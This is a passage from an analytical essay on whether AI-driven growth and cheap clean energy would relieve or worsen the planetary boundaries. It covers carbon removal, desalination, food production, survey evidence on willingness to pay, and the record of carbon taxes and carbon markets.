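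In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, Naudé (2026) calculates that waste heat would boil the oceans about 26 years after a superintelligent AI raised growth to 35% a year. The final step omits Naudé's own assumption that energy use grows 0.9 times as fast as output, and including it gives 30 years. Naudé also treats renewable energy as if it added as much heat as fuel does. People would surely stop this growth long before the oceans boiled, so a more useful warning is that, on the same assumptions, waste heat would reach 1 W/m² in about 11 years.

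### Would growth this fast happen?

Binder's growth rates show how fast factories could expand if people chose to maximize their growth. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is, which seems right.

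The calculation assumes that machines can do every job in mining, construction, manufacturing and power supply. Binder acknowledges this, and argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. Binder thinks AI that could do all remote work would already have most of the skills needed to control a robot, and robot bodies resemble cars in their parts and cost. This makes physical automation plausible once AI is capable enough, but it doesn't show when that will be.

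Critics also argue that if robots can do 95% of the work, the last 5% could become a bottleneck. Binder replies that people freed from the other tasks could move into the remaining ones, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This works only if those people can learn the remaining jobs and live near them. But even if the bottleneck then stopped growth completely, it would make little difference to the environment, because a 20-fold rise in energy use, to 400 TW, would bring it close to the level at which waste heat from fuels alone reaches the climate boundary.

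Weak demand is a more serious objection. A company builds another factory only if it expects somebody to buy its output. Binder estimates that bringing everyone up to the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so there is enough demand for a burst of three doublings, but not for decades of growth. Beyond that point, the argument relies mainly on rivalry between countries and between companies, which would reinvest because those that didn't would fall behind. If economies double every year, a country with a two-year lead has four times its rival's output.

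Governments could also forbid or slow the expansion. Binder accepts that regulation would cause delays but doubts that it could stop growth everywhere, because factories would move to places that allowed them. This argument is stronger against a ban on robots than against rules on how robots get their power. By Binder's own figures, an economy that used only nuclear power would still double in 17 months, so a government that required nuclear power would give up some growth, but far less than a government that banned robots.

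The historical record favours slower growth. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a published debate on AI and growth, one participant argues that growth has sped up before, sometimes to double digits, and could do so again. The other replies that American growth stayed near 2% a year through electricity, the chemical industry and computers. Binder's work suggests AI could be different because none of those earlier technologies could manufacture more workers. Still, simulations with less complete automation give much lower figures. RAND, an American research institute, modelled 2025 to 2045 and found that embracing AI agents could raise growth by 3.8 percentage points. Added to 2% growth, that is close to the strong-growth case.

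For the planetary boundaries, the most important gap in Binder's model comes from its input-output tables, which record what industries buy from one another. Nobody sells a stable climate, a clean river or the survival of a species, so the model has no entry for any of them. It can show growth slowing because copper has become harder to mine, but not because forests have been lost.

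## Projections for each boundary under cheap clean energy

Integrated assessment models cover the forests and rivers that Binder's model leaves out, because they link the economy to the land, air and water. In May 2025, Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues published the first study to project most of the planetary boundaries with such a model, in *Nature*. They did not model AI or an economic boom, but they tested clean energy with and without changes in farming, and the difference between the two cases matters a great deal for forecasts of abundance.

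### What the IMAGE study found

Their model, IMAGE, starts from assumptions about population, income, technology and policy. It estimates demand for food and energy, the land, fertiliser, water and fuel needed to meet it, and the resulting effects on the environment. Van Vuuren and colleagues expressed the results in terms of eight of the nine planetary boundaries, leaving out novel entities. The Planetary Security Initiative's *Exploring pathways for world development within planetary boundaries* (2025) lists the eight.

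The baseline assumes that current trends continue and governments add no new environmental policies. The world would then breach every boundary except ozone by 2050, according to *New global model shows how to bring environmental pressures back to 2015*, a summary by PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency where van Vuuren works. *Finding a Path for Global Development Within the Limits of the Planet*, a more detailed summary by the Japanese agricultural research centre JIRCAS, reports only five breaches, with fresh water and ocean acidification very close to their limits and air pollution roughly constant.

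PBL may have confused worsening conditions with crossed boundaries in its summary. *New quantifications*, from the Stockholm Resilience Centre, which had two researchers on the study, describes conditions as worsening for every boundary except ozone. The limits have also changed since then, and the 2026 assessment already counts the freshwater and acidification boundaries as crossed. All the summaries show poor results for climate and nutrients, and both are well inside the high-risk zone by 2050.

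Van Vuuren and colleagues then added climate policy strict enough to limit warming to 1.5°C, which is the closest they came to testing clean energy by itself. The air gets cleaner as people burn less fuel, and new forests help the land boundary. But some of the clean energy comes from crops grown for fuel, which take up land. The Potsdam Institute's *How the world can develop without ruining itself* (2025) reports that climate policy alone would not get every boundary out of the high-risk zone even by 2100. Very cheap solar power would remove the need for most energy crops, so an abundant economy could avoid this extra land use.

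The full package adds four measures, three of which are mainly about food.

| Measure | Target for 2050 | Boundaries it mainly helps |
|---|---|---|
| Climate policy | On course for 1.5°C | Climate, acidification, aerosols |
| Diet | 80% of people adopt a low-meat "planetary health" diet | Land, nutrients, biosphere, climate |
| Food waste | Half as much | Land, nutrients, biosphere |
| Water efficiency | 30% less water for irrigation, 20% less for energy, homes and industry | Fresh water |
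| Nitrogen efficiency | Crops absorb 70 to 80% of the nitrogen farmers apply, up from 50% | Nutrients |

With all five, environmental pressures in 2050 would be roughly at 2015 levels and would keep easing after that. The world was already outside safe limits in 2015, when the air held about 400 ppm of CO2. It would still exceed the limits for climate, nitrogen and phosphorus, and biosphere integrity in 2100.

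By a rough calculation, using nitrogen more efficiently and halving food waste would not be enough to bring its use within the limit. Farmers use 165 Tg a year, and crops absorb about half of it, or 82 Tg. If crops absorbed 80%, the same harvest would need 82 ÷ 0.8 = 103 Tg. Assuming people now waste a third of their food, halving that waste would let farmers grow about a sixth less, which would bring nitrogen use down to 86 Tg. That is still above both the limit of 62 Tg and the high-risk line of 82 Tg. The remaining cut would have to come from eating less meat, since animals eat much of the harvest, or from recycling the nitrogen in manure and sewage. Population growth would make the limit harder to meet.

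Van Vuuren and colleagues concede that near-universal changes in diet "may be overly optimistic". Cheap clean energy could deliver much of the climate policy in this package and would help with water. But it gives people no reason to eat less beef, and cheaper food might lead them to waste more.

### Richer and poorer futures

Climate researchers share five stories about the future, called the shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs). The IMAGE baseline is SSP2, the middle one. Van Vuuren and colleagues also ran SSP1. *Enhancing engagement between the population, environment, and climate research communities* describes SSP1 as a world that gradually turns towards sustainability and uses less energy and fewer resources in the long run. In SSP3, rivalry between countries slows both economic growth and technology.

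SSP1 came out best, and SSP3 was worse than the baseline on most indicators despite its slow economic growth. Slow growth therefore does not protect the boundaries by itself. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of income, because SSP3 also has rapid population growth in poor countries, and SSP1 has low population growth and more efficient use of resources.

SSP5 is the richest of the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and runs on fossil fuels. The IMAGE study left it out, but Elmar Kriegler and colleagues modeled it in detail in 2017 and found that demand for food could double over the century and demand for energy could triple. In its best-known version, SSP5-8.5, radiative forcing reaches 8.5 W/m², compared with 1.9 W/m² in SSP1-1.9, the greenest scenario in *Climate refugia on the Great Barrier Reef fail when global warming exceeds 3°C*. The present value is 3.1 W/m² and the planetary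 boundary is 1 W/m², so even the greenest scenario stays above the boundary.

SSP5 and SSP1 differ far more in environmental damage than in growth. World output grows by roughly 3% a year this century in SSP5 and by a little over 2% in SSP1. Most of the gap in radiative forcing comes from fuel choice and climate policy. SSP5 assumes that fossil fuels stay attractive for decades, which cheap solar power has made doubtful. Neither pathway covers the future AI optimists have in mind, in which the world is at least as rich as in SSP5 and its energy is as clean as in SSP1.

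World3, an older model from the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*, projects worse outcomes. It tracks population, industry, food, resources and pollution. In *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model for Examining the Impact*, Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025) added data centres that increase pollution and found the effects they expected. This shows that World3 can include AI, but the researchers assumed the extra pollution. An earlier World3 scenario with exceptionally fast technological progress is more relevant. It avoids collapse, but the rising cost of the technology eventually lowers industrial output. That cost would shrink if AI made research and construction very cheap.

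### The optimists' case

*Energy Superabundance* (Vernon and Dourado, 2022) rests on the idea that energy can replace almost any other resource. With enough energy, people can make fresh water from the sea, grow vegetables without fields and turn CO2 into plastic. They can also fuse smooth desert sand into grains rough enough for concrete, so builders would not need to dredge rivers and lakes for it. Making all the world's construction sand this way would take about a third of today's total energy use, so nobody will do it until energy is very cheap.

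Vernon and Dourado define superabundance as 40 kilowatts per person, compared with 2.4 for the world and 9.2 for the United States in 2019. For today's population, that would be about 330 TW, or 16 times current use. If all of this energy came from nuclear reactors, the waste heat alone would use up nearly two thirds of the climate boundary. Vernon and Dourado expect people to use much of the energy for travel. A rocket flight from Los Angeles to Sydney would take about 20 times as much energy as the same trip in a jumbo jet.

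Vernon and Dourado cite a price elasticity of −0.57, at which people double their energy use only if energy gets 70% cheaper. By the same formula, the price would have to fall by more than 99% for energy use to reach 40 kilowatts per person, unless people also became much richer.

The Breakthrough Institute's *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* reaches a similar conclusion, starting from a love of wild places. It argues that people harm nature mainly by depending on it for firewood, bushmeat and low-yield farmland, and that cheap modern energy reduces this dependence by letting people live in cities and grow more food on less land. The land needed to feed the average person has halved since the mid-1960s.

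In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to improve carbon removal, clean energy and lab-grown meat enough to make fighting climate change far less costly and disruptive. He also hopes for a second Green Revolution in farming, and describes growth of 20% a year in developing countries as a "dream scenario". At that rate their economies would double in under four years.

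The argument about cost is strong because many environmental policies fail when they are expensive, and a government that could remove CO2 or desalinate water cheaply would have few excuses left for not doing so. None of these writers claims that cheap technology is enough. Amodei says that human factors also hold back progress on climate, and the manifesto's signatories accept that wild nature will still need a political movement to defend it.

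But one premise of the manifesto counts against abundance. Its signatories observe that most of the places people have left alone are mountains, deserts and northern forests, where nobody has found an economic use for the land. Cheap energy and robots would make such places useful, and they would lose that protection. Vernon and Dourado, for example, look forward to new cities in dry regions that could make their own water, with fast aircraft to connect them.

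The table sorts the nine boundaries by what cheap clean energy can and can't do. The last column is a judgement for the strong-growth case, in which output grows 5% a year on mostly clean power.

| Boundary | What cheap clean energy relieves | What it leaves or makes worse | Likely direction without new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Emissions from power, transport and much of industry | CO2 already in the air, methane from cattle | Worsens more slowly |
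| Ocean acidification | The same CO2 emissions | CO2 already in the air | Worsens more slowly |
| Aerosols | Soot and sulphur from burning fuel | Dust, ammonia from farms | Improves |
| Ozone depletion | Very little | Nitrous oxide from fertilised soil | Recovers slowly |
| Freshwater change | Water supply near coasts | Inland irrigation, dams | Mixed |
| Land-system change | Demand for firewood and energy crops | Pasture, animal feed, new building | Uncertain |
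| Biogeochemical flows | Fossil fuel used to make fertiliser | Fertiliser use, as it gets cheaper | Worsens |
| Biosphere integrity | Some of the damage from warming | Habitat loss, building in remote places | Worsens |
| Novel entities | The energy cost of recycling and destroying waste | More plastics and new chemicals | Worsens |

### Taking CO2 back out of the air

Returning the CO2 concentration to 350 ppm within decades would require removing CO2 from the air as well as using clean power. The most direct method is direct air capture, in which machines draw air over a material that binds CO2, then heat the material to release the gas for burial underground.

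Each ppm of CO2 in the air weighs about 7.8 billion tonnes. Going from 426 ppm to 350 therefore means taking out

76 × 7.8 billion = about 590 billion tonnes,

or more than 15 years of today's fossil emissions. The real total could be twice that. The air and the ocean freely exchange CO2, as an article from the World Economic Forum (2017) points out, so the sea would release some of its store as the air got cleaner, and so would the land. Together they have absorbed roughly half of what people emitted. If they released it in the same proportion, machines would have to remove about 1,200 billion tonnes.

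The ocean is still absorbing CO2 from past emissions, so the atmospheric concentration would start to fall by itself once emissions stopped. A slow clean-up would therefore require less removal than a fast one.

Jia and Kirk (2026), in *The inconvenient truth about direct air capture*, estimate that capturing and storing each tonne of CO2 takes 1,500 to 3,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy. The figures in the table are calculated from this range and treat all of the energy as electricity.

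| CO2 to remove | Energy per tonne | Years of the world's present electricity | Average power over a 50-year clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 590 billion tonnes | 1,500 kWh | 31 | 2 TW |
| 590 billion tonnes | 3,000 kWh | 62 | 4 TW |
| 1,200 billion tonnes | 1,500 kWh | 63 | 4 TW |
| 1,200 billion tonnes | 3,000 kWh | 126 | 8 TW |

At today's energy use of about 20 TW, the job would be close to impossible, but in an economy that used 100 TW, it would take 2 to 8% of the supply for 50 years. The optimists are therefore right that abundance would change what is feasible in terms of energy.

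AI might also make air capture machines more efficient. According to MIT researchers, the physical minimum for capturing a tonne of CO2 from air is 133 kWh. Capture at a coal plant's chimney, where the gas is far more concentrated, uses about four times its own minimum. If air capture did as well, it would need about 530 kWh per tonne, roughly a third of Jia and Kirk's lower figure. *An ecosystem of carbon dioxide removal reviews* (van der Spek, Bardow and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 800 papers and found that most designs still need 4 to 12 gigajoules of heat per tonne (about 1,100 to 3,300 kWh), with no downward trend.

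Jia and Kirk object that air capture wastes clean electricity while people are still burning fossil fuels. A kWh of solar power that replaces coal prevents about 1 kg of CO2, but the same kWh in an air-capture plant removes only 0.3 to 0.7 kg, so it makes sense to close the coal plants first. This objection gets weaker as coal disappears, and it doesn't apply to CO2 already in the air.

The present industry is tiny. Zurbriggen, Brazzola and colleagues (2026), in *Short-term action is key for gigaton-scale Direct Air Capture by 2050*, report that it captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024. They estimated its future size by assuming that it would grow as fast as earlier technologies did:

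| Growth like that of | Capture in 2050, median | With strong policy support |
|---|---|---|
| Liquefied natural gas (4% a year) | 20 million tonnes a year | 180 million |
| Ammonia plants (11%) | 70 million | 600 million |
| Wind power (20%) | 250 million | 1,600 million |

Completing the clean-up in 50 years would require capturing 12 to 24 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, at least seven times the best of these results. If robots built the plants, capacity could grow faster than any technology in the table. If it doubled each year, the industry would reach the required size in about two decades. Reaching that size would require a customer willing to order more than 20,000 plants the size of Stratos in Texas, which Occidental Petroleum designed to capture 500,000 tonnes a year.

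Finding someone to pay for carbon removal may be the hardest part, because a lower CO2 concentration benefits everyone and nobody can sell it. Taxpayers are currently the main source of money. The US government offers $180 a tonne, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank critical of the subsidy. At that price, removing 590 billion tonnes would cost about $106 trillion, close to a year of world output. Spread over 50 years, that is about 2% of today's output each year, or 4% for the larger amount. If output grew at 5% a year, the same annual bill would be about 1% of output by 2050. Today's plants cost more than $180 per tonne removed, but very cheap energy would help. At 2 cents per kWh, the energy for each tonne would cost $30 to $60.

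A rich world could afford the clean-up, though each country would still prefer others to pay. Van der Spek and colleagues conclude that the industry can grow only with targeted, long-term government support like that given to renewable power. The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal assessment finds that governments' pledges so far fall short even of the removal needed in scenarios that rely on it as little as possible.

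Companies have some uses for captured CO2, but few help the climate. Oil producers pump it underground to push out more oil, and synthetic jet fuel releases it again within hours. Vernon and Dourado propose storing it in plastic. Each tonne of polyethylene made with CO2 from the air locks up 3.1 tonnes of the gas, and if electricity cost less than 2 cents per kWh, this plastic could compete with plastic made from oil. They calculate that if people threw away 3 billion tonnes of it a year, landfills would absorb all of humanity's past emissions in 150 years, and the world might run short of CO2. Plastic sales would pay for the carbon removal. But the world would have to make about six times as much plastic as it does today, which would ease pressure on the climate boundary and raise it on the novel entities boundary.

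Ocean acidification would respond first. Aragonite saturation is only 0.01 past its limit, and surface water adjusts to changes in atmospheric CO2 within about a year. A fall of 2 or 3 ppm in CO2 would probably bring saturation back within the limit, though the deep ocean would take far longer to recover.

### Fresh water from the sea

Desalination is the optimists' best example of how cheap energy could relieve pressure on fresh water. Vernon and Dourado report that it takes 2.6 kWh per cubic metre (10 kWh per 1,000 gallons) and that its cost has fallen by about 75% in 40 years. Israel gets more than half of its water from desalination. People consume about 1,200 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year, and replacing all of it with desalinated water would take about 3,200 TWh, or 11% of the world's electricity.

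Most of that water goes to farms, though, and many are far from the sea or high above it. Lifting a cubic metre of water by one kilometre takes another 2.7 kWh even with a perfect pump, which doubles the energy needed. Farmers also pay much less for water than cities do. Growing a tonne of wheat takes around 1,000 cubic metres of water. At 30 cents per cubic metre, about the price at the cheapest desalination plants today, that water would cost $300, more than the wheat usually sells for.

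Free energy would not close that gap, because at 2 cents per kWh, energy accounts for only about 5 of the 30 cents. The rest goes mainly to building and running the plant, and robots could cut those costs. Even then, desalination would only reduce what people take from rivers, while dams, forest clearing and above all climate change would still disturb river flow and soil moisture.

### Food made without farmland

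Pressure on the boundaries for land, nutrients and wildlife would fall most if people could make food without fields. Indoor farms grow plants on stacked trays under electric lights. They recycle their water, so little fertiliser escapes into rivers. They also need few pesticides.

Lettuce grows well indoors, but grain needs enormous amounts of light. Vernon and Dourado cite estimates of 150 kWh per kilogram of rice and almost 400 for wheat. At 400 kWh per kilogram, growing all the world's wheat indoors would take 11 times the world's present electricity supply. They suggest that better plants and lights might reduce this to 30 kWh per kilogram of grain, but wheat and rice together would still use twice the electricity the world now produces. They expect indoor farming to remain more expensive than field farming for decades, and think it may never become cheaper.

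With superabundant energy, the land saving would still be large. If growing wheat indoors took 30 kWh per kilogram, Binder's sunny-site panels could power production of the world's entire wheat crop from about 7 million hectares of desert, compared with about 220 million hectares of wheat fields today. But people would have to choose indoor wheat over less expensive field wheat, which robots would be making even cheaper.

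Indoor farms have struggled to grow even salad profitably. Bowery Farming, an American company that investors once valued at more than $2 billion, closed in late 2024, and its rival Plenty filed for bankruptcy a few months later. Indoor farms' main cost problem was the electricity for lighting, which field crops don't need, so a steep fall in electricity prices would help them more than most businesses.

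Microbes are a more promising source of food than indoor wheat. Some bacteria live on hydrogen and CO2, and factories can grow them in tanks and dry them into a protein powder. In 2021 Dorian Leger and colleagues estimated that microbes fed by solar power could yield more than ten times as much protein per hectare as any staple crop. The Finnish company Solar Foods opened its first factory for such a powder in 2024, with a capacity of about 160 tonnes a year, compared with the more than 300 million tonnes of meat the world eats annually.

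Cultured meat, grown from animal cells in tanks, is also at a very early stage. Regulators in Singapore, the United States and Australia have approved some products, but these remain rare and expensive. The cells need sugars and amino acids, which today come mostly from crops, so cultured meat reduces farmland only if it turns feed into food more efficiently than an animal does. It should be much more efficient than cattle, but its advantage over chickens is less certain.

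Price may not determine whether cultured meat replaces farmed meat. Florida and Alabama banned the sale of cultured meat in 2024, when hardly anyone could buy it, partly to protect ranchers. Cheap AI research might well produce a convincing cultured steak, but lawmakers with farmers in their districts could still oppose it, and diners who care where a steak comes from could still refuse it.

Pasture and feed crops take up most of the world's farmland, so replacing most livestock with food made by microbes would free a great deal of land. The microbes would need nitrogen too, but the sealed tanks they grow in leak very little of it.

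### Chemicals and plastics

Nobody has projected the boundary for novel entities in this way, though extra production puts pressure on it more directly than on any other boundary. If the output of hazardous chemicals kept growing almost as fast as the economy, as it has since 2000, economic growth of 5% a year would roughly triple that output by 2050.

Cheap energy would help with waste. The manifesto's signatories expect it to make recycling metal and plastic cheaper than producing them from raw materials, and very hot furnaces can destroy some of the most persistent chemicals. But somebody has to collect the waste first, and furnaces can't recover plastic fragments already spread through the soil and the sea.

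AI can also help chemists invent substances much faster than laboratories now test them. The same tools could predict which ones are toxic, so testing might keep up, but a company earns money from a new chemical and usually nothing from learning that it is dangerous. The boundary concerns only untested chemicals, and the world exceeds it under today's rules. Testing every chemical before sale could in principle meet the boundary even at ten times today's output.

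## Surveys and laws on paying for environmental damage

Somebody has to pay for safety tests on every new chemical, and for machines that take CO2 out of the air. If people become more willing to pay as they get richer, abundance could fund the clean-up of the damage it causes. Economists have measured that willingness with surveys. The laws that governments have passed and repealed show how often it leads to people actually being charged.

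### What richer people offer

Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up for an improvement, such as a cleaner river. Most such improvements have no market price, so researchers have to ask people. In a contingent valuation survey, they describe a project and a way of paying for it, such as an extra yearly tax. They then ask people for the most they would pay, or whether they would pay a specific amount. If the amount varies from person to person, the share who accept each amount shows how demand falls as the price rises.

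The usual equation is

willingness to pay = k × income^ξ

where k is a constant and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the income elasticity. At ξ = 1, someone with twice the income offers twice as much, which is the same share of income. Above 1, the share rises with income, as it does for luxuries. Below 1, richer people offer more money but a smaller share of what they have.

*Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2025) combines 396 of these surveys from 74 countries. The average offer was $164 a year, about 0.4% of average income. Its central estimate of the elasticity is 0.59, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.72. The table shows how a tenfold rise in income would change people's offers at four of the paper's estimates.

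| Surveys | Elasticity | Offer after income rises tenfold | Share of income offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0.28 | 1.9 times as much | Falls by 81% |
| All | 0.59 | 3.9 times | Falls by 61% |
| Europe | 0.82 | 6.6 times | Falls by 34% |
| Quarter with the highest incomes | 1.91 | 81 times | Rises eightfold |

In Stokey's growth model, σ is also the income elasticity of willingness to pay for a given cut in pollution. Pollution eventually falls only if σ is above 1, and the central estimate is too low for that.

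The estimate for the highest incomes would reverse that conclusion, but its 95% range runs from about 0.85 to 3, so the true value could be below 1. Drupp and colleagues also divided the data in several other ways. A split at the median shows almost no difference, with estimates of 0.68 below it and 0.71 above.

Respondents in these surveys don't have to pay what they offer, so they can offer more than they would actually pay. Felix Schläpfer argued in 2008 that they also take hints from the amounts interviewers mention. That would make the answers of rich and poor people too similar and the estimated elasticity too low. The surveys also compare people with different incomes, which may not show how one society's offers change as it gets richer.

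Offers should rise as nature gets scarcer, too. Drupp and colleagues calculate

yearly rise in nature's value = ξ × (growth in income − growth in what nature provides)

with nature's value measured relative to ordinary goods. Between 1993 and 2016, world GDP per person grew by 1.82% a year while their index of nature's services shrank by 1.01%, so the value rose by 0.59 × 2.83 = 1.7% a year. If incomes grew by 5% a year and nature kept shrinking at the same rate, the value would rise by about 3.5% a year and double every 20 years. A government that weighed costs against benefits would then approve more protection each decade, even though people's offers grew more slowly than their incomes.

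### Are richer countries more willing?

In the largest international survey, *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (2024), Andre, Boneva and colleagues asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69% said yes, including 78% in the poorest fifth of countries and 62% in the richest fifth. Willingness tended to fall as GDP per person rose, with a correlation of −0.47. According to Fortune (2024), Americans were the ninth least willing, and Britons, Canadians and New Zealanders were also near the bottom.

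This fits Drupp and colleagues' result, because 1% of a high income is much more money than 1% of a low one. At an elasticity of 0.59, people who would give at most 1% of a small income would give at most 0.39% of an income ten times as large. Exposure to climate damage also plays a part. The University of Bonn (2024), where some of the researchers work, reports that willingness was higher in the countries global warming has hit hardest, many of which are poor.

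Respondents who said yes did not have to pay anything, so the researchers tested the question on 2,000 Americans, who could divide $450 between themselves and a climate charity. Those who had said yes gave more, so the answers are some evidence of willingness to pay, at least in the United States.

Support for an actual tax follows a similar pattern. Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries for *Fighting Climate Change* (2024). In high-income countries, 37% supported a carbon tax that returned the money in equal cash payments, compared with 59% in middle-income countries. The real gap is probably smaller, because the middle-income samples came from people with internet access, who tend to be more urban and educated, and in most countries educated people were more supportive of climate policy. People with higher incomes were more supportive in only seven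 of the 20 countries. Access to public transport predicted support more consistently.

Support depended heavily on how the money would be used. In high-income countries, it rose to 63% when the tax would pay for environmental infrastructure. A video explaining how climate policies work also increased support, but one about the damage from climate change did not.

Meat puts heavy pressure on the land and nitrogen boundaries, but only 30% of people in high-income countries and 36% in middle-income ones supported a tax that would double the price of beef.

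An older theory predicts that people in richer countries care more about the environment. From the 1970s, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people who grow up without worrying about food or safety turn to "post-material" goals, such as self-expression and a clean environment. Riley Dunlap and Angela Mertig tested this in 1995 with a survey of 24 countries and found that people in poor countries were at least as worried about the environment as people in rich ones. Axel Franzen and colleagues later found more concern in richer countries, using surveys that put more weight on whether people would accept higher prices and taxes to protect the environment.

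Inglehart replied that people in poor countries worry about the environment because their air and water are dirty, while people in rich countries worry because of their values. That may well be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, since the theory can then explain concern at any income.

Recessions provide another kind of evidence, because incomes change within the same country. Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found in 2011 that when unemployment rose in an American state, its residents searched the internet less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". But Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed the same Americans in 2008 and 2011 and found little link between economic hardship and changes in their views on climate. They thought signals from political leaders mattered more. Even if Kahn and Kotchen are right, a sudden fear of losing work differs from a permanently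 lower income.

### What polluters pay for carbon

Governments have done more to price greenhouse gas emissions than any other environmental damage. The World Bank's *Carbon pricing raises over $107 billion in government revenue* (2026) counts 87 carbon taxes and permit markets. They cover just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne, twice the price of a decade ago. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reported in *Carbon pricing mechanisms are evolving to meet a broader range of policy objectives* (2025) that the share of emissions covered across 79 countries rose from 15% to almost 27% between 2018 and 2023.

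If unpriced emissions are counted at $0, the world average carbon price is about $6 a tonne. Governments collect even less, because they give many permits away. They raised $107 billion in 2025, which is about 0.1% of world output, or about $2 for each of the roughly 54 billion tonnes people emitted.

Few polluters pay close to the cost of the damage they cause. Ritchie and Rosado (2026), in *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions?*, found that less than 0.5% of the world's CO2 emissions are priced above $100 a tonne. The median published estimate of the damage is $103 a tonne, while most carbon markets charge less than $10. A price of $100 a tonne would add about 15% to the cost of filling a car with petrol.

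Rich countries generally charge more for carbon emissions than poorer ones. The World Bank's *Carbon Pricing Dashboard* lists each scheme with its main price. Among national schemes with a price, the median is $52 in high-income countries and $5 in upper-middle-income ones, and no low-income country has a scheme in force. These medians exclude the European Union's joint market, where a permit costs $85. But prices differ far more among rich countries than between rich and poor ones. Norway charges $170, Japan's carbon tax is $2, and the United States has no national price.

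The next table puts the support that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues measured in 2021 and 2022 beside the World Bank's prices for 2026.

| Country | Support for a carbon tax with cash payments | Main national carbon price per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 27% | $64 |
| France | 28% | $52 |
| Denmark | 31% | $116 |
| Australia | 34% | $25, large industrial sites only |
| United States | 34% | None |
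| Japan | 35% | $2 |
| Canada | 42% | $68, industry only |
| South Korea | 53% | $10 |
| Mexico | 56% | $4 |
| Indonesia | 66% | $1 |
| India | 70% | Market open, no price yet |
| China | 79% | $12 |

Carbon prices tend to be higher in countries where fewer people say they want the tax. Existing prices may partly explain this, since Germans and Danes were already paying for carbon when they were surveyed, and an extra tax is less appealing to someone who already pays one. Still, majority support in a survey is not enough to produce a high price, and several governments have set a high price without it.

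### Charges that lasted and charges that fell

Sweden introduced its carbon tax in 1991, at 250 kronor a tonne, as part of a reform that also cut income taxes. The rate is now 1,450 kronor, or $155, although the tax covers only 40% of the country's emissions. Julius Andersson compared Sweden with a weighted mix of similar countries and found that the tax had lowered transport emissions by about 6% in an average year.

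The American market in sulphur permits is the other famous success. In 1990 Congress set a limit on sulphur dioxide from power stations, divided it into permits and let companies trade them. Companies that could cut emissions cheaply did so and sold their spare permits to companies that couldn't. Emissions fell quickly, at far lower cost than the industry had predicted. Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins, who reviewed the programme in 2013, give part of the credit to railway deregulation, which had made it cheap to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming.

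Several other rich countries retreated.

- **Australia** began charging large emitters A$23 a tonne in 2012. Tony Abbott won the 2013 election on a promise to "axe the tax", and parliament repealed it in 2014. Since 2023 a narrower scheme has covered about a quarter of emissions.
- **France** planned to raise its tax on fuels from about €45 a tonne in 2018 to €86 by 2022. The yellow vest protests began in November 2018 and the government froze the rate. It is still €45, so inflation has lowered its real value.
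- **Canada** stopped charging consumers for carbon in April 2025, though it still charges industry. H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* reports that carbon tax revenue worldwide fell by 20% in 2025, largely because of this decision.
- **The European Union** had planned to open a second carbon market, for heating and road fuel, in 2027. In late 2025 its governments and parliament agreed to wait until 2028, and the World Bank's 2026 list still has the market under development.
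- **Shipping** came close to a worldwide charge. In October 2025, after the United States had threatened supporters with tariffs and port fees, members of the International Maritime Organization voted 57 to 49 to put off the decision for a year. Even on the original timetable, the charge would not have applied before 2028.

Most of the charges that fell or stalled were visible on household fuel or power bills. Charges on industry have lasted better. The EU's first carbon market, which covers power stations, factories and flights, has run since 2005 and raised almost $49 billion in 2025. Some visible charges have also survived, including those in Sweden and Germany. Germany's price on fuels raised about $18 billion in 2025, although only about a quarter of Germans in the survey would have supported it.

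Canada ended its consumer carbon charge even though the government returned most of the money to households. Mildenberger and colleagues found that Canadians underestimated their rebates, and that telling them the true amount made them slightly less favourable to the tax, especially if they voted Conservative. In France, Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre found that most people, including many who would have gained, expected to lose from a tax whose revenue the government shared out equally.

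Once a charge is in place, though, voters sometimes protect it. Washington State voters rejected a carbon price in 2016 and 2018. Their legislature passed one anyway, and in 2024 about 62% of voters voted against repealing it. The price there is now $65 a tonne, more than twice California's.

### A price without a limit

China's national market opened in 2021. By the World Bank's figures, it covers 52% of the country's emissions. It shows how a carbon price can coexist with rising pollution. The government gives companies free permits in proportion to what they produce, so a power station pays

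price × (emissions − benchmark × output)

The benchmark is the emissions per unit of output that the government allows for free. Suppose it is 0.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour and a permit for one tonne costs $12. A plant that emits 0.9 tonnes pays $1.20 per megawatt-hour, but it would pay $10.80 if it had to buy every permit. A plant that emits 0.7 tonnes earns $1.20 per megawatt-hour, so it profits by generating more.

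This design charges for environmental pressure per unit of output above a set level, but doesn't limit total pressure. In an economy growing by 5% a year, every plant could meet its benchmark while emissions rose with output. The Chinese government says it will introduce absolute limits by 2030. India's market opened in 2026 and covers about 477 million tonnes, according to Down To Earth's *India among biggest new carbon markets*. It also sets targets per unit of output, as does Canada's scheme for industry. Poorer countries have good reason to choose this design, since a fixed limit could hold back industries they are still building. The EU carbon market and the American sulphur market instead limit total emissions, so a boom raises the price of permits without raising the limit.

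### Nitrogen, pesticides, water and plastic

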